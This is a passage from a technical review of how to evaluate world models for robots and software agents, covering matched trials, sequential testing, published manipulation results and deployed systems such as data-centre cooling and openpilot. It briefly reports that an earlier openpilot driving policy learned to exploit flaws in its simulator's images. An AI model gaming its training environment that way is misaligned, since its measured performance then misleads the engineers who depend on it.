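They can use fewer picks by testing both systems on the same bin layouts. Suppose that in every hundred layouts, the planner turns 15 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures. About 155 matched layouts would then be enough to detect the gain. Matching helps because some layouts are easy for both systems and others are hard for both. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies on five starting layouts, both policies always succeeded on three of the layouts and mostly failed on another.

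Repeating a few layouts many times is less useful than testing more layouts. The shirt-folding test had 25 attempts per policy but covered only five of the layouts that a robot might meet. Picks from the same bin also tend to have similar outcomes. If each bin supplies ten picks for one system, and outcomes within a bin have a correlation of 0.1, the engineers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many picks, or about 550 per system.

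### Random order and blinded scoring

Conditions can change during a trial without anyone noticing. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on four of the layouts, then failed all eight attempts on the same layouts after someone reorganised the laboratory. If the engineers tested the direct policy one week and the planner the next, they could mistake the effect of such a change for an effect of the planner.

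The engineers can prevent this by tossing a coin for each matched layout to decide which system goes first. A successful pick changes the bin, so someone has to put the object back and compare the layout with a saved image before the other system tries. If that takes too long, the engineers can randomly assign whole bins to one system or the other and allow for the similarity of picks from the same bin when they analyze the results.

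The person who resets the bin shouldn't know which system comes next, because small changes in a layout can make a grasp easier. The scorer shouldn't know which system made the pick either, but anyone watching the robot can recognize a planner that pauses before every movement. One solution is for a second person to score photographs of the bin and the delivered object, while the control software records the time.

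### Stopping early without fooling oneself

If engineers check the results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear, an ordinary significance test will produce more false positives. With ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, a planner with no effect has about a 19% chance of reaching significance at least once. Adding more picks to an inconclusive trial and testing again causes the same problem.

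Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a test that lets an evaluator comparing two policies check for a winner after every trial. The evaluator first sets the permitted false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials. Before the first trial, the software works out which combinations of successes would justify declaring a winner after each trial. It spreads the permitted false-positive rate evenly over the trials and keeps the total within the limit whatever success rate the two policies share.

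STEP saves many trials when the difference between policies is large. One towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and another in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Two closer comparisons, 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%, were still undecided after 100 trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that gaps of this size would need about 500. They warn that an undecided test is not evidence that two policies are equally good.

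For the bin, the engineers could set a maximum somewhat above 290 picks per system and stop earlier if the difference is large. STEP handles only success or failure and assumes independent trials, so measuring throughput or using picks from the same bin requires a different method. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the gain and leaves fewer picks for noticing broken jars. Showing that breakages are rare would take far more picks even if the trial ran to its maximum.

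A stopping rule cannot detect a faulty set-up. In an earlier version of one experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a software error kept the policies' rotation commands from reaching the arm correctly. The team could still compare the two systems as they had run, but the result did not apply to the policies they had meant to test.

### Choosing the conditions

A trial under conditions that resemble the training data can miss a benefit that appears only when conditions change. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* makes this criticism of the evidence that policies can work without predicted futures at run time, because that evidence comes from such trials.

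To get variety, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. A central server gave each evaluator two of seven policies without identifying them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting conditions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and chose the better one. The team ranked the policies from 612 such comparisons, using a statistical model that allows a policy to be stronger on some kinds of task than on others.

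To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 episodes. The ranking from paired comparisons matched these results more closely than a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 episodes per policy did. This comparison favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference results came from its own tasks, but it still suggests that testing policies on a few standard scenes is a poor way to predict how they perform across many.

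The engineers can borrow RoboArena's blinded pairwise comparisons, but a RoboArena ranking wouldn't isolate the world model's contribution. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. They also run the policies on remote servers, which adds a delay. They found the delay negligible for tasks with stationary objects, but it could make a comparison less clear when planning time matters.

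The bin-picking trial also has a narrower purpose, which is to predict performance on one line. The simplest way to choose its conditions is to sample bins at random from several weeks of normal work, so that each kind of object turns up as often as it does in use. Suppose the true success rates are these:

| Object | Share of picks | Baseline | Planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tins | 70% | 74% | 88% | +14 |
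| Soft packages | 20% | 65% | 71% | +6 |
| Glass jars | 10% | 52% | 42% | −10 |
| All picks on the line | 100% | 70% | 80% | +10 |

A trial with equal numbers of each object would show an average gain of only 3.3 points, and a trial with tins alone would show 14. The gain on the line is the weighted sum

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\,(p_{2,k} - p_{1,k})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of picks that involve object type $k$, and $p_{1,k}$ and $p_{2,k}$ are the success rates of the baseline and the planner on that type.

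Sampling in these proportions gives a good estimate of the overall gain but a poor one for glass. Only about 29 of each system's 290 picks would involve a jar, so an observed 10-point loss would have an interval from about −36 to +16. The engineers could add jars until each system has 200 glass picks, which would narrow the interval to about −20 to 0, and then weight glass at 10% when calculating the overall gain. If the loss is real, they could use the baseline for jars, which would raise the overall gain to 11 points.

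## What closed-loop trials on robots and software agents have found

Published closed-loop trials give the bin-picking engineers some grounds for optimism, but little evidence about a working line. World models have clearly helped simulated agents look around and recognise things. The gains in handling objects are smaller or less certain, and most trials on real robot arms are small. The best-controlled experiments are on world action models, and two of them seem at first to give conflicting results on whether a robot needs predictions while it works.

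### Planning at run time

*World-in-World* had simulated agents plan with world models in four kinds of task. As in the bin-picking design, a base policy proposes several plans, and the planner uses the world model's predictions to choose one. The main base policy is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The table compares this policy acting alone with its best result using any world model.

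| Simulated task | Episodes | Base policy alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 551 | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Navigating to the place shown in an image | 144 | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about an indoor scene (score) | 184 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 200 | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The recognition gain has a 95% interval from about 9 to 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The agent also took 4.1 steps per episode instead of 6.2. The navigation gain of 16 extra successes in 144 episodes is less certain, with an interval from about 0 to 22 points. All sixteen world models tested with this policy raised the navigation success rate at least slightly, but they were all compared with the same baseline result. If that baseline was low by chance, all sixteen gains are overstated.

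For the robot arm, the gain is only four extra successes in 200 episodes, and five video models used without further training gave no gain. *World-in-World* suggests that contact between a gripper and an object is much harder to predict than a change of view. This result is the most relevant to the bin.

The benchmark also reports a much larger manipulation gain, from 24.0% to 44.7%, for a weaker base policy. But 44.7% is about what the vision-language model achieved with no world model. In navigation, a simple rule-based policy also improved greatly, from 2.1% to 22.9%, but remained well below the vision-language model alone. A world model seems to help most when the policy proposing the actions is poor. The bin-picking arm already succeeds in 70% of episodes, so the engineers should expect gains closer to the smaller ones.

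Even the recognition gain may not come entirely from better planning. The agent used the generated images both to decide where to move and as extra views of the hidden object when it gave its answer. The base policy alone also used less computing time. With one model, raising the average number of simulated futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased recognition from 53.4% to 61.0%. A scorer that chose among the same plans without predicting anything might have produced some of this gain.

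Visual quality was a poor guide to success. SVD, a video model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% in recognition after further training on recorded actions and the views that followed. Wan2.1, which has 14 billion parameters and produces good-looking clips, reached only 58.3% without that training. Controllability was a better guide, but the benchmark measures it by how closely the predicted view matches the real one after an action, so the finding is partly about accuracy. The best recognition result came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that takes text prompts and had no further training. For planning, the useful test is therefore whether the model correctly predicts the view after the agent moves, regardless of how it takes instructions.

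V-JEPA 2 showed that a planner using a latent-state model can make real robots reach for, grasp and move objects in laboratories that were not in the model's training data. Its comparison with a Cosmos video model shows which of the two world models is better for planning, but not how much planning itself helps. V-JEPA 2 also did better at grasping and placing than Octo, a direct policy, but the two systems differ in pretraining and training data as well as prediction, so the gap can't be attributed to prediction alone. The trials were also small. Eight successes in ten attempts, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% for the success rate.

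Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, ran more attempts on a harder contact task, in which a KUKA arm had to lower a wrench over a nut that could turn when touched. They compared their system, PL-MPC, with an earlier one, TD-M(PC)². Both systems plan with the same design of latent-state world model and were trained entirely in a simulator. PL-MPC changes how the system learns from rewards and how it scores plans. For example, it keeps several estimates of the reward that will follow a plan and lowers the plan's score when they disagree, so the planner is less likely to choose a plan that looks good only because one estimate is wrong.

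PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 attempts on the nut size used in training, compared with 19 of 31 for the earlier system. On two new sizes, it succeeded in 17 of 30, compared with 14. Across all sizes, PL-MPC's success rate was 11.5 percentage points higher, with an interval from about −6 to +29. The trial on the real arm used only one trained policy per method, although results in simulation varied widely between training runs. On one balancing task, for example, PL-MPC's average score was 387 with a standard deviation of 255.

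The simulator results make the improvement more believable. The same two policies succeeded in 81.0% and 67.5% of 200 simulated episodes, and each one's success rate was 6 to 7 percentage points lower on the real arm at the training size. But both policies plan with a world model, so even if the improvement were certain, it would not show that planning beats a direct policy.

### Training on imagined experience

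In *DayDreamer* (2022), a four-legged robot learned to stand up and walk in about an hour by practising in a world model built from its own movements.

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supplements a robot arm's real practice with imagined experience. The arm first attempts the task. Software then slightly changes the recorded movements, and a video world model predicts what the cameras would have seen if the arm had made the changed movements. A separate network judges whether each imagined attempt succeeded. Imagined data make up at most 30% of the policy's training data, and the share stays low while the policy is uncertain about its actions.

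The baseline, HIL-SERL, learns by trial and error on the real arm while a person steps in to correct it. Both methods used the same arm, the same 20 demonstrations and the same rules for human help.

| Task | Real experience only | With imagined experience |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster button | 84% | 95% |
| Inserting a block into a hole | 63% | 95% |
| Picking the right object from a plate | 66% | 95% |
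| Picking an object and placing it in a container | 55% | 84% |
| Moving a ring to another pillar | 10% | 42% |
| Average success | 56% | 82% |
| Average training time | 83 min | 64 min |

This is close to the matched baseline that the engineers would want. The world model also brings what it learned from large video collections and needs extra computers during training, but both come with adopting a world model. The main weakness is that the paper doesn't state how many attempts each success rate is based on, so a reader can't calculate a confidence interval for the 26-point gain.

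A test on the block-insertion task, where the full method reached 95% success, raises a further doubt. Without the rule that limits imagined data while the policy is uncertain, success fell to 61%, slightly below the baseline. Without the rule that balances imagined successes and failures, it fell to 76%. Oddly, removing both rules did less harm than removing either one alone, with success at 86%, though training took more than twice as long. The rules may interact, or results may vary a lot between training runs. If results vary, some of the 32-point gain on this task could be luck.

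Xue and colleagues also tested WMPO, a method that improves the policy entirely inside the same world model. It beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks and averaged 69%, well below the mixture of real and imagined attempts. Training took about nine hours on average. WMPO depended indirectly on real practice, because the world model had learned from real attempts.

Xue and colleagues measured how closely the model's predicted images matched held-out recordings, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-based score in decibels where higher is better. Further training on demonstrations alone raised the score only from 8.5 to 10.3. Training on the robot's own attempts, which included failures and recoveries, raised it to 28.4. The test recordings were also robot attempts, which favours that training data, but the policy has to learn in those same situations.

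WorldSample trained one task at a time in a relatively fixed scene, so the engineers would still need to check whether the gain holds when the mix of objects in the bin changes.

### Comparing whole robot systems

Developers of world action models often report that their systems beat direct policies. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a policy that is built on a pretrained video model and predicts images and actions together. In experiments on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading direct policies.

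On a leaderboard from NVIDIA, by contrast, a direct policy, BiMind v0.5, succeeded in 49.2% of 1,200 attempts, while two world action models, Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action, succeeded in 46.2% and 42.9%. BiMind's 3-point lead over Praxis-1 could be due to chance, but its 6-point lead over FLUX 3 Action is less likely to be.

Engineers can't tell from either result whether prediction helps, because the systems also differ in pretraining, training data and size. Praxis-1, for example, has more than three times as many parameters as BiMind. A buyer can still use such results to choose a finished system, as long as the test resembles the buyer's work.

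PhAIL, a leaderboard for physical robots, tests a job much like the bin-picking example. As *Introducing PhAIL* describes, an operator puts items into one tote, and a robot arm moves them one by one into another. Each model gets hundreds of runs on the same arm with the same objects, and the operator doesn't know which model is running. The leaderboard reports units per hour and the average time between failures or human assists.

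The first four models were all direct policies, so their results are not evidence for or against world models, but they show how low the starting point can be. According to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a set of slides from April, the best model worked at 5% of human throughput, and the robot ran for about four minutes between human assists. At that rate, it would need help about 120 times in an eight-hour shift. GR00T, one of the four, also lost 22 percentage points when something blocked the camera.

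Speed and reliability matter separately. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but argues that speed is not the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In a 20-hour day, a robot that is three times slower would do nearly seven hours of human work, while one with 5% of human throughput would do only one hour. If a robot needs help every four minutes, it can't work through the night unless someone stays with it.

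Epoch AI considers transfer a bigger problem. Most demonstrations show robots tuned to particular tasks and settings, and Epoch advises against assuming that a skill will carry over unless someone has shown that it does. World action models are supposed to help with transfer, so it matters whether anyone has tested their predictions under new conditions.

### Switching off prediction while the robot works

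*Fast-WAM* compares four versions of one policy, so it can attribute a gain to prediction. All four start from the same pretrained video network, but they differ in whether they also train on video prediction for the robot tasks and whether they predict the future at run time. The table gives their success rates on two sets of simulated tasks.

| Trains on video prediction | Generates a future at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
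|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Yes | Yes, together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Yes | Yes, before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training on video prediction added 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Generating a future at run time made almost no difference on average, but it increased the time the robot took to choose its next movements from 190 to 810 milliseconds.

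The RoboTwin average hides large differences between tasks. On pressing a stapler, the version that skipped run-time prediction succeeded in about 94% of attempts, and the version that generated a future first succeeded in about 54%. On placing a can in a basket, the rates were 70% and about 33%. Across the other 48 tasks, the version that generated a future first led by about a point on average. It did better at moving a can next to a pot, for example, by 98.5% to 89%. Predictions at run time may therefore help with some movements and harm others.

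On a real robot folding towels, the version without video training succeeded in 10% of attempts, far below the others. The paper doesn't state how many attempts each version made. π0.5, a direct policy with extensive earlier training on robot data, had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time. Video prediction may partly make up for a lack of robot data, in which case it would add less for a team that already has plenty.

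These tests mostly used tasks like those in the training data. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions in *iWAM*. They trained one policy in the style of *Fast-WAM*, which skips run-time prediction, and another that generates a future and then chooses actions to bring it about. Both policies used the same video network and an action network of the same size. For the real-robot tests, both were trained on DROID, a collection of manipulation recordings from 564 scenes, and then attempted new tasks in new surroundings.

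| Test | Skips run-time prediction | Generates a future first |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar simulated tasks | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, altered versions of those tasks | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| Three new simulated tasks, DROID training | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Three new real tasks, DROID training | 13.3% | 80.0% |

On familiar tasks, the two policies performed almost equally, as in *Fast-WAM*. On the new real tasks, the policy that generated a future succeeded in 48 of 60 attempts and the other in 8, a gap too large to be due to chance. Asked to put three blocks in a bowl, the policy that skipped prediction placed at least one in 80% of attempts but never all three. It also sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or didn't try again after missing the right object once.

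This result should be read with caution because Kapoor and colleagues were developing a rival to *Fast-WAM* and trained their own version of it for DROID. They also trained the video and action networks one after the other in the policy that generated futures, but together in their version of *Fast-WAM*. But they report that *Fast-WAM* did even worse when they trained its networks in sequence, so the difference in training order probably doesn't explain the gap.

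A more important limit is that policies can handle new tasks without predicting the future. In the simulated DROID tests, π0.5 averaged 65% and succeeded in 95% of attempts to put a cube in a bowl, a task on which the *Fast-WAM*-style policy never succeeded. That policy's failure may therefore have more to do with how it used its video network than with not predicting the future. But π0.5 had much more robot training beforehand, so we can't tell from its result how well a direct policy would do with the same data.

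Kapoor and colleagues then asked how much of a prediction the robot needs. Video models of this kind start with random noise and turn it into images over several passes through the network. In principle, each pattern of noise leads to one particular future. Their method, iWAM, learns a shortcut between the two that works in both directions:

1. In training, the model converts a recorded future back into the noise that would have produced it.
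2. It makes a single pass forward from that noise, and the action network learns from the model's internal features during the pass.
3. On the robot, the model starts from fresh noise, makes one pass and never generates the images.

This policy succeeded in 51 of the 60 real attempts, about the same as the policy that generated a full future. In simulation, it responded about six times faster. Another version generated a rough future in a single step and succeeded in 92.5% of simulated attempts, compared with 96.7% for the slower version. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the policy needs enough information to single out one possible future, but not a precise picture of it.

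For the bin-picking line, the results on familiar tasks are the better guide as long as the objects and surroundings stay much the same. If new products arrive every week, the trial should include products that neither system has seen, because run-time prediction could matter most for those. iWAM is faster, but it generates no future images, so the engineers have no prediction error to measure or bound.

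### Software agents with a world model to consult

Software agents can also use a world model to predict the result of an action before taking it, such as clicking a button on a web page or running a command that deletes files. The world model can be a language model that takes a description of the current screen and the proposed action, and writes a description of the screen that would follow. This is most useful when the action is hard to undo, because an agent can often learn more by trying an action it can easily reverse.

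*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested whether agents built on language models would use a simulation when it was optional. At each point, an agent could act in the real environment or first try an action in the simulation. Many agents tended not to use the simulation even when it improved their foresight, and this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models.

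When agents did consult the world model, the benefits were inconsistent. Some generated only one possible future, so they had nothing to compare it with. Others trusted their own reasoning over the simulation's result, or did not consider what would happen if they acted differently. These mistakes would waste even an accurate simulator, though an agent may be right to ignore a poor one.

The robot planner in *World-in-World* did not choose whether to consult its world model, because its control loop simulated the proposed plans and scored the results. This may be part of why it benefited. A developer of a software agent could test whether that choice matters by comparing three versions on the same tasks: one with no world model, one that may consult it, and one that must consult it before any action that can't be undone. If only the third version did better, the problem would lie in how the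 agent decides when to consult the model. If the third did no better either, the next things to check would be the model's accuracy and how the agent uses its predictions.

The study appeared in January 2026, so it doesn't cover agents released since then. Its finding about larger models is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as agents improve, but newer agents may have learned to use tools better. A developer can easily check a particular agent by counting how often it consults the simulator and how often the result changes what it does.

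The engineers can collect the same figures for the arm. If their planner almost always picks the movement that the direct policy would have made, the world model can't be responsible for much of a gain. If the planner often picks a different movement, they can look among those cases for both the extra successes and the new failures.

### The trials side by side

The gains below are differences in success rate unless otherwise noted in the table. PhAIL most closely matches the conditions of a working line, but its first results did not include a world model.

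| Trial | Use of the world model | Matched baseline? | Gain | Closeness to operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *World-in-World*, recognition and navigation | Planning at run time | Partly: same base policy, less computing | 14.5 and 11.1 points | Low: simulated buildings |
| *World-in-World*, manipulation | Planning at run time | Partly: same base policy, less computing | 2 points, could be chance | Low: simulated arm |
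| V-JEPA 2 | Planning at run time | No: different pretraining and data | Better than Octo at grasping and placing | Moderate: real arms in laboratories, but very slow |
| Boyalakuntla and colleagues | Planning at run time | No: both systems use a world model | 11.5 points, could be chance | Moderate: real arm, one contact task |
| Xue and colleagues | Imagined training experience | Nearly | 26 points, number of attempts not stated | Moderate: real arm, one task at a time |
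| *Fast-WAM*, video prediction in training | Training only | Yes | 8 points on RoboTwin, 4 on LIBERO | Low: simulation |
| *Fast-WAM*, future generated at run time | World action model | Yes | Between −1.2 and +0.9 points | Low: simulation, mostly familiar tasks |
| Kapoor and colleagues, future generated at run time | World action model | Nearly: different training schedules | 67 points on new real tasks | Moderate: real arm, new surroundings, 20 attempts per task |
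| *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* | World action model | No: different pretrained networks | More than twice the generalisation | Moderate: real robots, new tasks |
| NVIDIA leaderboard | World action model | No: independently built systems | 3 and 6 points worse than a direct policy | Unclear: a fixed set of test tasks |
| *Introducing PhAIL* | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Highest: timed picking on a real arm, with human assists counted |
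| *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* | Optional simulation for software agents | Not applicable: tests whether agents use it | Inconsistent | Unclear: test environments |

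## Evidence from systems in service

Learned predictive models have affected working equipment in at least four documented cases: the cooling of a Google data centre, video compression at YouTube, plasma control in a fusion experiment, and a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars. The compression and driving systems reached users, while the other two were trials on working equipment. In all four cases, the system's developers also measured the result. Only the cooling controller used its model to compare actions while running, as the bin-picking planner would.

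### Cooling a server floor

A large data centre cools its servers with dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. At the Google site, each unit had its own PID controller, a standard type that corrects deviations from a target without predicting what will follow. Because the controllers worked independently, some units could do little work while others ran at full capacity.

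Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tried a planner that sets all the units together. Its world model is linear:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u_{t-k} + C\,d_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ holds the temperatures and air pressures at step $t$, $u$ the fan speeds and valve openings, and $d$ the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, which the planner can't change. The matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ are learned. Each step lasts 30 seconds. At every step, the planner searches again for settings that keep temperature and pressure near their targets while using little fan power and water.

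To collect training data, Lazic and colleagues varied the fan and valve settings at random for three hours, within a range known to be safe and with a limit on each change. They also trained the same kind of model on two other datasets and ran the planner with each model for about a day. Running costs were 7% higher with the model trained on a week of records from the old controllers than with the one trained on random changes, even though the week of records contained 56 times as much data. Costs were 27% higher with the model trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it calculated to be best. The model trained on random changes gave the lowest running costs at every combination of server load and water temperature they examined.

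This is the best evidence in the study that the quality of the model matters, because the planner and the equipment stayed the same. The old controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could fit their records by learning the offset instead of the effect of the valves. Recordings of the arm's direct policy have a similar weakness, so a few hours of deliberately varied movements, kept within safe limits, could improve the bin-picking model more than weeks of ordinary picks.

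The comparison with the old controllers is weaker. The team compared one day of the planner with a week of PID control. The costs below are in the units of the planner's own objective.

| Incoming water | Server load | PID controllers | Planner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler | Lower | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Warmer | Lower | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Cooler | Higher | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
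| Warmer | Higher | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The planner did worse when the cooling job was easiest. It cut costs by about 6% overall, and by about 9% when it controlled the temperature in front of the servers directly. These percentages cover only server-floor cooling, and only the periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, about three quarters of the data in the comparison above. One day of data from dozens of units is also much weaker evidence than the number of units might suggest, because they all shared the same weather and workload. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure would need a longer experiment.

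The planner also coordinates the units, which the old controllers did not, so some of the saving may come from coordination that a simpler rule could provide.

### Compressing video for YouTube

A video encoder must set how strongly to compress each frame. If it uses too much of its data allowance on a quiet opening, less remains for a later action scene. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes training MuZero to choose these settings in place of the hand-designed rules in libvpx, a widely used open-source encoder. For each frame, MuZero picks a setting, which is a whole number from 0 to 255.

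MuZero's world model predicts a latent state after each choice, rather than an image, and uses that state to estimate quantities such as the quality and size of the encoded video. During training, MuZero simulated 200 possible continuations before each choice, and then the encoder compressed the real video. MuZero earned a reward for beating its own past average on the same video, first by staying within the size limit and then by improving quality. A plan that looked good only because the model was wrong would therefore tend to lose this comparison once the real encoder had run.

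Mandhane and colleagues tested the finished system without search because searching takes too long for everyday encoding. The system instead used the setting its network gave the highest probability. The world model helped train the policy but was not used at run time.

On 3,062 five-second clips, the best version of MuZero needed 6.28% less data than libvpx for the same peak signal-to-noise ratio, the pixel-based quality score it had trained to improve. The standard error was 0.19 percentage points across five training runs. For the same score on VMAF, a measure of perceived quality, the saving was only 1.88%. This version exceeded the size limit in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx.

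Google DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average 4% reduction in bitrate after MuZero went into production on part of YouTube's traffic. The announcement doesn't explain how the company made the comparison or which measure of quality it used. Google DeepMind (2023) repeats the figure and adds that MuZero now also helps decide how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references.

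An engineer can compare a learned compression policy with hand-written rules almost perfectly by encoding the same clip with both. This comparison measures the saving from the learned system as a whole. Isolating the effect of search through the world model would require a second policy with the same network and training videos but no search.

### Avoiding instability in a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Higher pressure produces more fusion, but it can trigger a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field breaks and reconnects. The plasma may then collapse and damage the machine.

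Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Their world model takes measurements of the plasma and a proposed action, and predicts the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds later. The action consists of the total power of the heating beams and one setting for the plasma's shape. The controller learned inside the model from this reward:

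$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\beta_N$ is the predicted normalised pressure, $T$ is the predicted tearing likelihood, from 0 to 1, and $k$ is the highest likelihood the designers accept. Each training step began from a real recorded plasma state and looked only one step ahead, so errors could not build up over a rollout. During an experiment, the trained controller acts directly on the measurements without searching.

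In the reference runs, a conventional controller kept the plasma stable at a pressure of 1.7, but when its target was 2.3, the plasma tore and collapsed. With $k$ set to 0.5 or 0.7, the new controller kept the plasma going until the planned end. The run at 0.5 achieved more pressure over time than the reference run at 1.7.

The most cautious setting, 0.2, failed. The model could predict the instability 300 milliseconds before the collapse, and the controller tried to cut the beam power. But the power was already at the minimum that operators had set for a different reason, and the controller had not been trained with that limit. A safety limit that is missing from the world model can therefore cause a failure. If the bin-picking arm has a maximum speed or a forbidden zone, its planner needs to account for it.

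All but one of the session's earlier plasma runs collapsed, compared with two of the later runs, which used the new controller. The second of these two collapses followed an unrelated loss of plasma current. The comparison somewhat overstates the controller's benefit, because the order of the runs was not random and the earlier group includes runs in which tearing began before the controller was due to take over. A trial that assigned each run to a controller in advance would have counted those runs against the new controller.

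Seo and colleagues also report that the controller lowered the tearing likelihood in 98.6% of unstable cases, but the world model itself predicted those responses, so the figure mainly confirms that training worked. The plasmas that survived are much better evidence, though there were only a few. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

An earlier controller provides a baseline that is closer to matched. It estimated the current risk of tearing without considering the effect of the next action, and it adjusted only the beam power. The new controller scored higher on a measure of fusion performance, under conditions more prone to tearing. But the two ran in different experiments, and the new one could also change the plasma's shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of predicting an action's effect.

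### A driving policy trained in generated video

The company comma.ai sells a device that runs software called openpilot and adds driver assistance to existing cars. This is the only one of the four cases where the world model generates video, and the only one where the system operates among the public.

Earlier versions of the driving policy trained in a simulator that shifted recorded camera images to show the view from a slightly different position. The simulator could not show large changes in the car's speed, so the policy did not reliably choose a sensible speed on the motorway. The policy also learned to exploit flaws in the simulated images.

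Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, compare training in this simulator with training in a learned one. The company then introduced the learned model in stages. *openpilot 0.10* used it to tell the policy which action to take, but kept the old simulator's images. It also passed those images through the compression that generated video would need, to check that the lost detail did no harm. *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, switched to generated images as well. Training now works as follows:

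1. The world model generates five frames per second of a drive, and each frame responds to the policy's steering and acceleration.
2. The model also sees one second of what happened later in the recorded drive, so it can suggest an action that returns the car to the human driver's path.
3. The policy learns to predict that action, while the training software adds delays and errors like those of a real car.

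The world model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving. The car runs only the much smaller policy.

To check that the model responds to actions, the company commanded a one-metre movement to either side and measured the movement in the generated video. It also started the policy at various speeds on a simulated empty motorway, and the new version settled on a suitable speed more confidently than its predecessors. According to the release notes, most people who run nightly test versions now prefer the mode in which the learned policy controls speed to the older cruise control.

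Drivers' choices are a real outcome that release notes rarely include. But people who install nightly versions are enthusiasts, and their preferences can't show that the cars are safer. The notes don't include figures for crashes or how often drivers had to take over. *comma.ai openpilot*, a third-party summary of the release, reports that the system has driven more than 300 million miles, but almost all of those would have been driven with earlier policies.

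The notes also argue that a policy smaller than its simulator won't learn to exploit the simulator's errors, but this is a hypothesis, and the release includes no direct test of it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, still lists sensitivity to the model's errors as a drawback of training driving policies this way.

One reason to keep the world model out of the car is that planning with it is slow. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) reports that existing latent-state models for driving are either accurate but slow to run, or fast but not good enough for planning. Its new design is about 100 times faster and evaluates 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. When the planner aimed for a point 20 metres ahead, it missed by 4 metres on average. With 8,192 paths the average miss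 fell to 2.8 metres, but if computing time grows in proportion, each decision would take about 26 seconds. The planner was also given a real future image as its goal, which no car on the road has. In the same research, reusing part of the world model's training raised an ordinary policy's driving score from 80.2 to 85.4, which is another reason to use such models before deployment.

### Products that contain a world model

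Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced a world model for simulation in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the model builds on a general video model from Google DeepMind and generates camera images and laser-scanner data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather, and create scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement.

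The main appeal of testing with a learned world model is that it can generate rare scenes, but engineers have no recordings to check those scenes against. A generated elephant, for example, may look realistic but move in a way that makes the test too easy.

Asianet Newsable's *What Is Waymo World Model* (2026) reports Waymo's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. If correct, the figure is strong evidence for the safety of the whole service, including its sensors, maps, other simulators and choice of streets. Waymo published it in the same week it announced the world model, so the model probably contributed little to most of those miles. Its contribution could be measured by counting the faults it exposed that other tests missed, then checking how many were real.

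Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has also built generative driving models, called GAIA, for simulation. As with Waymo, the existence of these models does not show how much they help. For robot makers, most of the relevant results still come from the laboratory trials described earlier.

### Why these applications were favourable

The cooling, compression and fusion systems have much in common, and openpilot shares some of it. The table adds the bin-picking planner for comparison.

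| System | Decision | Feedback | Objective | Protection from a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Fan and valve settings | Sensor readings every 30 seconds | Cost at a target temperature and pressure | Fixed ranges and limits on each change |
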